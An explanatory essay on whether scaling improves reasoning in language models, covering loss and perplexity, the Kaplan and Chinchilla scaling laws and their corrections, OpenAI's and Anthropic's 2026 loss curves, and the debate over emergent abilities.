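# Will scaling keep improving reasoning in language models, and what evidence would show it?

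## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since the late 2010s, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger, training them on more text and using more computing power. Researchers call this scaling. Well-informed people disagree about whether scaling will keep improving the models' reasoning, up to the level of human reasoners and past it, partly because they mean different things by "scaling" and "human-level". Reasoning here means getting from given information to a conclusion through intermediate steps, as a mathematician does in a proof or a doctor in a diagnosis.

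Scaling displaced an older approach, in which programmers tried to write human expertise down as rules. In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out anything the doctors could not put into words. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a feature in the news outlet Transformer, describes the shift away from this approach. The researcher Rich Sutton called what it taught the Bitter Lesson, which is that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to rebuild human thinking by hand.

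In December 2026, researchers still disagree about whether scaling will keep improving reasoning in language models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's newest models predict text better than their predecessors and have produced results on open problems in mathematics. But some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expect scaling alone to fall short.

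### The vocabulary

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might handle "chocolate" as one token and "chocolatier" as two or three. The token it predicts depends on its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, and at each position an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. For example, after "The capital of France is", the adjustment raises the probability of "Paris".

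Loss is the measure of how badly the predictions go. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

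A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. If three tokens got probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their individual losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the overall loss is the average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. People use the two terms loosely. Stanciuc's article says OpenAI's "perplexity scores" fell from about 0.99 to under 0.8, but perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these figures are losses, also called log-perplexities.

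A model that predicts text can also be used to compress it, so *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent terms. A code built on the model needs about −log₂ p bits to store a token of probability p, which is two bits when p is 0.25 and one bit when p is 0.5. Better predictions therefore make the compressed file smaller. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from this process.

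A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on and how that text is split into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that differences in either make it hard to compare developers' figures. Loss also doesn't always reflect ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the deliberately extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a token that appears in the text, yet it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

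Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The developer gives the model tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the training procedure makes highly graded behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the grader can be a set of tests that the software must pass. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn during RL, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

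Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Asked to multiply 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before giving 408. OpenAI trained its o-series models, including o3, with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Thinking compute is the compute a model uses while answering. It increases with each token of written reasoning and each extra attempt at the same problem.

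A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, a benchmark might contain 500 programming problems and score a model by the share of its solutions that pass their tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

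### Three claims that are easy to run together

*LLM progress* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Although this is phrased like a physical law, intelligence has no agreed unit, and the laws that researchers have fitted most securely describe something narrower than intelligence.

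A scaling law, in the usual sense, is a fitted formula for loss. Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes it as just an equation for how a model's loss on test text falls as some input, such as training compute, grows. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the curve, and extend it to a model they have not yet paid for, which is how Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, present its use. A simple version is

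L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are numbers that the researchers fit to their measurements. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the excess over the floor by about 0.89, so an excess of 1.00 becomes 0.89, then 0.79 after another tenfold increase, then 0.71. Such a law can hold perfectly and still describe returns that shrink. The formula contains no date and no term for reasoning.

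A calendar trend plots capability against date, as in a chart of the best ECI score or the longest time horizon by release date. It reflects everything that changed over that period, including larger budgets, better chips and new training methods, without separating their effects.

The scale-suffices claim, the ambitious one, is that more compute and data, used with known kinds of methods, will produce human-level reasoning in general.

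A loss law could hold while a calendar trend fails. If training budgets grew tenfold every two years and then stopped growing because money or electricity ran short, the formula relating loss to compute would be as accurate as before, but the yearly gains would end unless they had another source. A calendar trend can also speed up. Writing for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models, plotted against release date, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is a sharp break in a calendar trend, but the chart doesn't show compute, so we can't tell from it whether any scaling law failed. Raschka, looking at the same data, wished for a version with training operations on the horizontal axis.

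The slope of a capability trend over calendar time also depends on which companies made advances and when. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the growth rate of the best ECI score to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and argued that only OpenAI sped up then, and that Anthropic did not see a similar acceleration until late 2025. If this is right, the industry trend combines separate company trends that each sped up once. We can extrapolate such a trend, but we need a reason beyond the trend itself to expect it to continue.

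A calendar trend can also hold while the scale-suffices claim fails. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. If they are missing and someone finds them in time, scores would keep rising without a visible kink, even though the known methods had not been enough. Scores might also keep rising because the benchmarks contain a lot of programming and mathematics, while the models don't improve at some kind of reasoning that no benchmark covers.

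So LeCun could be right when he says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," even if every fitted scaling law for loss holds and test scores rise for several more years. His opponents have to show that lower loss or higher test scores mean better reasoning, and that the improvement carries over to tasks outside the tests.

The phrase "known kinds of methods" needs a cutoff date, because without one the claim can't be tested. Someone who believed in 2022 that scaling would be enough and someone who believed a new ingredient was needed could both cite RL on written reasoning as proof that they were right. With a cutoff of December 2026, pretraining, RL and long written reasoning all count as known. The world models that LeCun's company AMI Labs is pursuing mostly don't count. These systems are meant to learn from observation how the world works and to predict the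 effects of actions. The boundary is blurry, though, because several of the leading AI companies are also working on world models.

### Which human, and at what?

People differ enormously in what they can reason about, and "human-level" doesn't specify which person the model has to match. It helps to distinguish three standards.

The unfamiliar-task bar is the performance of an ordinary person who meets a kind of task for the first time, with brief instructions and few tries. For example, an adult who has just been taught an invented card game will play it sensibly within a round or two. The bar concerns how little experience the learner needs. A Transformer feature reports that its writer became a competent driver after 50 supervised hours or slightly more, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. A system could drive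 better than any person and still miss this bar if it needed far more experience to learn. The bar is also not entirely neutral. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist interviewed for the feature, suspects that humans may be better only at learning what matters in a human world, for which evolution has prepared them.

The checkable-expert bar is the performance of a specialist on tasks whose answers a machine can verify quickly, such as writing a formal proof or a program that must pass tests. The recent mathematical results are on tasks of this kind. Most of the practice environments in which developers now apply RL also use such tasks, because an automatic check can provide millions of rewards.

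The open-ended-expert bar is the performance of a specialist on work where quality is a matter of judgement, such as choosing a research direction or deciding how a company should enter a new market. There may be no single right choice, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of many decisions led to a good result. That makes such work difficult to train for and to measure, so any verdict on whether models have reached this bar depends heavily on who did the grading.

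Clearing one of these bars does not imply clearing the others. Most adults clear the unfamiliar-task bar every week but will never prove a new theorem, and a chess program that beats every grandmaster cannot learn the card game. The rules of comparison also matter, particularly the number of attempts allowed. One correct proof in a thousand attempts is enough if a checker can reject the rest, but one good research idea in a thousand is much less useful to a scientist who must read them all. The scale-suffices claim is about reasoning in general, so it requires models to clear all three bars.

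### What "scaling" now includes

For several years, scaling meant using more parameters, text and compute in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning (RL) by giving the model more tasks to practise on and more attempts at each. They scale thinking compute by letting the model reason at greater length or try a problem many times. Pretraining and RL use compute once per model, while thinking compute is used for every answer.

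Much of the argument over whether scaling had "hit a wall" came from this change in what "scaling" meant. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits and said the major companies were turning to reasoning at the time of answering. A few weeks earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had discussed the same reports in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted. Clark granted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he called the talk of a wall false because compute spent after training now had to be counted too. The two accounts are compatible, since Caputo was describing the limits of pretraining alone and Clark was including the compute spent afterward.

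Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Loss alone would have shown almost no progress. Mowshowitz therefore objects that loss, as a measure of progress, leaves out "at least half the picture".

The kinds of scaling depend on one another. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training makes that knowledge accessible, and the software around the model, which developers call a harness, helps the model use it. On that view, extensive RL on a weak base model might soon stop helping because little knowledge would be left to make accessible. Yet the processes differ enough that each could fail on its own. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a pretrained model as an approximation of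 the distribution of its training data, and adds that RL changes the situation again. Pretraining could stall for lack of new text while RL kept producing gains. RL might raise scores on checkable tasks for years but do little for open-ended ones, where no program can grade the attempts. More thinking compute stops helping once a model's additional attempts only repeat the same mistake, but a better pretrained model that makes fewer such mistakes could make the extra compute useful again.

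## What do the laws for pretraining say, and have they held?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted influential early scaling laws for pretraining. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they plotted loss against size on two logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, which means multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor.

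"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss followed a power law in each input when the other inputs were plentiful. Loss was proportional to N^(−0.076) for the number of parameters N, to D^(−0.095) for the number of training tokens D, and to C^(−0.050) for compute C. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The model's shape had little effect, as changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

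The study also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies later built very large models on similar amounts of text. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, both learned from about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. First, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size at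 which loss was lowest. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be roughly 3.2 times as large.

They then tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model far larger than those in the experiments. It used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens), and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of their nine fixed budgets, so the extrapolation worked over a long range, at least as a guide to which of two models would be better.

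The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody could know whether "I really like" will continue with "chocolate" or "music". A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

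The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the penalty for finite size is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the penalty for finite text is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding the floor, E, gives a loss of about 1.94. The table extends the calculation to larger amounts of compute, with each tenfold increase split evenly between parameters and tokens.

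| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07, the next by 0.05 and the one after that by 0.04, and each requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about a hundred times the compute. Chinchilla's perplexity is 6.9, ten times the compute lowers it to 6.5, and the floor is 5.4.

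These returns in loss diminish steeply, but we can't tell from them how much a reduction of 0.05 matters. Once a model has learned grammar and common facts, the remaining avoidable loss may come mostly from tokens that are hard to predict without understanding the text, such as those in the last line of a calculation.

### Why the first two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mostly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all models and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, and so made extra text look less useful.

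Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause for the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token into a list of numbers the network can process. These are a negligible share of the total in a large model, but around half in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out bends the curve for small models, which the 2020 study used. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embedding parameters and simulated models in the 2020 size range. The best model size then grew with compute as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to the 2020 figure of C^0.73 and well above Chinchilla's C^0.50.

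They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Changing from the 2020 learning-rate schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed that it would lower it. Leaving out embeddings and studying a narrow range of model sizes had therefore led the industry to build models that were too large for their training data.

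The 2020 law also had no floor below which loss could not fall. This matters little for small models, whose loss is far above any such floor, but it matters a lot when extrapolating to larger ones. Starting from a loss of 1.94, the 2020 exponent for compute predicts a loss of about 1.73 after a tenfold increase in compute, while the Chinchilla formula predicts 1.86. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves would have to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

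### What the replication corrected

The Chinchilla study also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published formula was inconsistent with the study's two other methods. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a chart in the Chinchilla paper, then refitted the formula.

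The worked example shows the inconsistency. At the best split of a budget, moving a little compute from parameters to text should leave the loss unchanged, which requires α times the size penalty to equal β times the text penalty. With the published constants, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 respectively for Chinchilla, so it should have been smaller and trained on more text. Under the published formula, the best ratio at this scale is about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20.

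Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. The early stop also explained why the paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed the early stop.

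The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The two sides of the condition now nearly match for Chinchilla, at about 0.028 each, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. The 2022 study's main advice therefore still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed it by testing how the results respond to perturbations.

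The floor is much less certain. The correction raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, which is a bigger change than the gain either version predicts from ten times Chinchilla's compute. That predicted gain is about 0.07 in the original fit and 0.05 in the corrected one. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor in the original fit, but only 0.16 above it in the corrected fit. Both fits come from the same experiments, so estimates of the remaining room for improvement that rely on the formula should allow for a large error.

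Developers don't always want the lowest loss for their training budget either. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook-style account, notes that the ratio of 20 is optimal only for a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately train small models for much longer because small models are cheaper to run. In the corrected fit, a model with half Chinchilla's parameters and twice its text would need the same training compute and cost about half as much for each token it produced, with a loss only about 0.005 higher.

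### How well the formula extrapolates

The general pattern has held up well. Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, with diminishing returns. The same pattern appears in diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and restore it over several steps, not strictly from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to these models and again found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, although the best models used 2.2 to 6.7 times more text than Chinchilla's rule prescribes.

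Precise forecasts are harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the original study's lower-compute runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula had matched the full dataset closely, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a rival formula on another collection of runs. The Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. When the fit used a more limited selection of runs, its error far outside the range was about six times the rival's.

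A close fit to small models is weak evidence for predictions about much larger ones, because several formulas can fit the same small models but give different predictions at larger scales. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats this as a case of the Rashomon effect, the statistician's term for many different statistical models explaining the same data about equally well. An error of a percent or two in loss may be tolerable when planning the next training run, but it could be larger than the whole expected improvement in a claim about models with a thousand times the compute.

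### Why a power law?

Nobody has derived the Chinchilla constants from first principles, but there are two main ideas about why the curve has this shape.

One explanation for the power law is that language contains a huge number of separate things to learn, a few very common and most rare. Eric Michaud and colleagues developed this idea into the "quantization model" of scaling. Suppose that the k-th most common piece of knowledge is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that a model learns the most common pieces first. If the model has room for n pieces, its avoidable loss comes from all the pieces after the n-th, and the sum of their frequencies is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law. In this account, a model may learn each piece suddenly, but its total loss falls smoothly because it averages over a great many pieces.

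The other idea, which Yasaman Bahri and colleagues worked out, is geometric. It treats a model as estimating a smooth surface from scattered points, each of which is a training example. More points mean smaller gaps and smaller errors. If the surface has d dimensions, halving the gaps takes 2^d times as many points, which is 4 times for d = 2 but about 1,000 times for d = 10. The error again follows a power law in the number of points, with an exponent that shrinks as d grows. This would explain why progress is so slow in a domain as varied as language. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) instead relates the curve to redundancy in the data, because text that mostly repeats familiar patterns adds less.

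In all these accounts, the exponent depends on the data, so a developer who finds better text might get a steeper curve. None of them gives a reason to expect a power law to continue forever. For example, the curve would bend if the rare pieces of knowledge became rarer more quickly beyond some point.

### What happens when the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. If a developer adds parameters but no text, only the size penalty shrinks toward zero. With the published constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.85, barely better than the 1.86 from a tenfold increase in compute balanced between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar limit. In their data, a model eight times larger needed about five times as much text to avoid overfitting, or learning accidental details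 of its training text that don't help with new text.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, until they added practically nothing. Their fitted formula implies that no amount of repetition makes a dataset worth more than about 16 times its size in new text. Repetition can therefore usefully delay a shortage of text, but not indefinitely, and how soon the shortage matters depends on how much text is available.

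### The record of the strongest models

All these experiments used models that are small by today's standards. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that developers rarely publish the loss of their strongest models. In November 2026, however, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models, which are models that have finished pretraining but have not gone through later stages such as RL. OpenAI measured the loss of all 13 on the same held-out code from its own codebase.

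GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Newer models have gone below 0.8, and one reached about 0.76. We can't compare these losses with Chinchilla's 1.94, because OpenAI used different text, and code contains many predictable tokens such as closing brackets.

The loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz notes that the curve barely moved for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later stages of training. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration for METR by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards. With only 13 models, the ratio depends a good deal on the choice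 of fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the ratio as roughly four to ten.

A break this sharp could mean that pretraining has entered a much faster phase, or that OpenAI was mostly catching up, as the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. It then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research, along with computing power it had not been able to use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of that time, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

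If gw is right, the steep slope should be temporary, and the average over the whole period is a better guide than either of METR's lines. A fall from 0.99 in 2022 to a little under 0.8 in late 2026 is about 0.05 a year, which is more than twice the earlier rate but a third of the recent one.

Larger training runs and better methods are probably both part of the explanation, and both are compatible with gw's account. Size may still have mattered during the flat years, because GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. We would expect this from a scaling law, and it suggests that the curve was flat partly because OpenAI's other models of the period weren't much bigger than GPT-4. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.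 In the formula, more compute would lower the loss by increasing N and D, and better methods would lower it by changing the constants.

Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its average rises to 0.96. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden real progress around GPT-4o, making the curve look too flat. It can't explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

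The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he reports that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out dataset is small. The greater danger is that newer models have trained on more material like the test. Random error is probably a lesser danger, because every model was tested on the same files, so an unusually hard file would raise all their losses together. Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov checked this with 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using only text from after the models' training. Losses on code, web text and miscellaneous material were strongly correlated. This makes the objection less worrying, though OpenAI may have shifted its training mix more than the developers of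 those models did.

Techkoll reports that METR finds no matching break in two broad measures of ability, the ECI and METR's own capability index. The loss chart may exaggerate the change, but three METR researchers have suggested another possibility, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Better use of long outputs raises test scores without lowering the loss, so it could have kept scores rising during the flat years and made the later change in pretraining less visible.

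### Anthropic's curve, and the problem with dates

The best check so far is Anthropic's own loss curve, measured on different data, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's explanation well, because a company that didn't lose two years would have had less catching up to do. OpenAI's acceleration is also less likely to be purely an artefact of its test set, because a different test set shows some acceleration too. But if Anthropic's speed-up is real, OpenAI's delayed repair can't be the whole explanation, and something both companies share, such as larger budgets or better methods, must account for the rest.

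Neither curve tests the Chinchilla formula, because neither shows compute. Suppose a company's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.78, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor, as in the Chinchilla example. If the floor for its test set is 0.50, the company would have needed about 13 times the compute. If the floor is 0.65, it would have needed about 100 times. We don't know the floor or the compute, so we can't tell whether the model did better or worse than the law predicts.

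A real test would need each model's parameters, training tokens and compute, with the training methods held constant. It would be better if a developer fitted a law to its small models, published a forecast for a large one before training it, and then reported the result. Companies already have much of what this requires. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

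## Does lower prediction error bring better reasoning, and can the gain be forecast?

A model can lower its loss by learning that "Kingdom" often follows "United" or by learning to do arithmetic. Scaling laws for pretraining describe the total fall in loss without separating these sources. They can therefore be used to forecast reasoning only if better prediction requires reasoning at some point and the resulting gain is regular enough to extrapolate.

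### Why predicting text can take reasoning

A model that can multiply will predict the tokens after "417 × 268 =" more easily than one that can't, which will mostly guess because few training texts contain this product. Being able to work out the answer also helps a model predict the output printed beneath a computer program, or the last line of a proof. A model could memorise the answers, but a table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while long multiplication can be explained in a paragraph. Because a model has limited parameters and a great many such texts to predict, learning the method is the more efficient way to lower prediction error.

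This is the reasoning behind treating pretraining as compression. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team adopted this view and preferred loss to task-based benchmarks as its main measure. A model that predicts unseen text well must have found some structure in it, and the company uses this to explain why a small improvement in loss can greatly change a model's behaviour. The argument makes such changes plausible, but it can't be used to predict when they will happen. It also doesn't rule out that the model has sometimes found a shortcut that works on most of the text instead of the general method.

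Average loss can hide how much a model's reasoning has improved. Suppose only 10 tokens in a 1,000-token passage depend on reasoning. If a model raises the probability it gives each of those 10 from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss on them falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but its average loss on the passage falls by only 0.022, the same amount OpenAI's models gained per year during their flat period. A model could get the same reduction without reasoning any better, by making each of the other 990 tokens about 2% more probable.

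Prediction improves unevenly across tokens. In Meta's OPT models (125 million to 175 billion parameters), the biggest falls in loss at a given perplexity came from a limited set of tokens, and the set was similar in small and large models. To tell whether a model's reasoning has improved, developers should therefore measure loss on the steps of worked solutions separately from loss on other text.

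### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with up to about 7 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the version with 13 billion did much better. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. Wei and colleagues added that further scaling might bring more emergent abilities.

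Much of the early evidence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the BIG-Bench team gave each task two ratings. "Linearity" measured how steadily scores rose with model size, and "breakthroughness" measured the extent to which models succeeded only above some size. If tasks that need reasoning mostly rate high on breakthroughness, a smooth loss curve is little help in forecasting performance on them.

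Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. More than 92% of the apparent jumps on BIG-Bench occurred under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an answer that matched the correct text exactly, and the other only when the model ranked the correct option first. Both rules give a near miss the same score as nonsense. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

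The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, any wrong step makes the answer wrong, and the model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰. The table also gives the chance for a hundred-step answer.

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step answer correct | Hundred-step answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | practically 0% |
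| 0.80 | 11% | practically 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per step can improve steadily from 0.50 to 0.80 while the score on ten-step answers rises only to 11%. A further improvement to 0.99 raises that score to 90%. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly. A model with 0.99 accuracy per step would still fail most hundred-step answers, so the apparent jump on those would come later.

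This picture is a simplification, because some steps are harder than others and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. If a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.90 corrected half of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 0.95, and its success on ten steps would rise from 35% to 60%.

Wei and colleagues had seen part of this themselves. On several of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among models that still scored at chance. So both sides agreed that something improves before the score does, but they disagreed about whether to call the later jump a property of the model.

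The jump matters for many purposes, even if the underlying improvement is smooth. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that fails its tests is of little use. All-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure such work, so a developer may still see a model go from useless to useful within one or two generations. The objection only refutes the claim that nobody could have predicted the change. Anyone who had measured accuracy per step could have extended that curve and estimated when whole answers would start to succeed.

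Some irregularities remain even when scoring gives partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models of several sizes on the same text and plotted their task scores against loss. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On several tests, including school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, and then rose. On multiple-choice tests, this threshold remained when the researchers gave partial credit for the probability a model placed on the right answer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of later work, concludes that a careful choice of measure reduces the irregularity without eliminating it.

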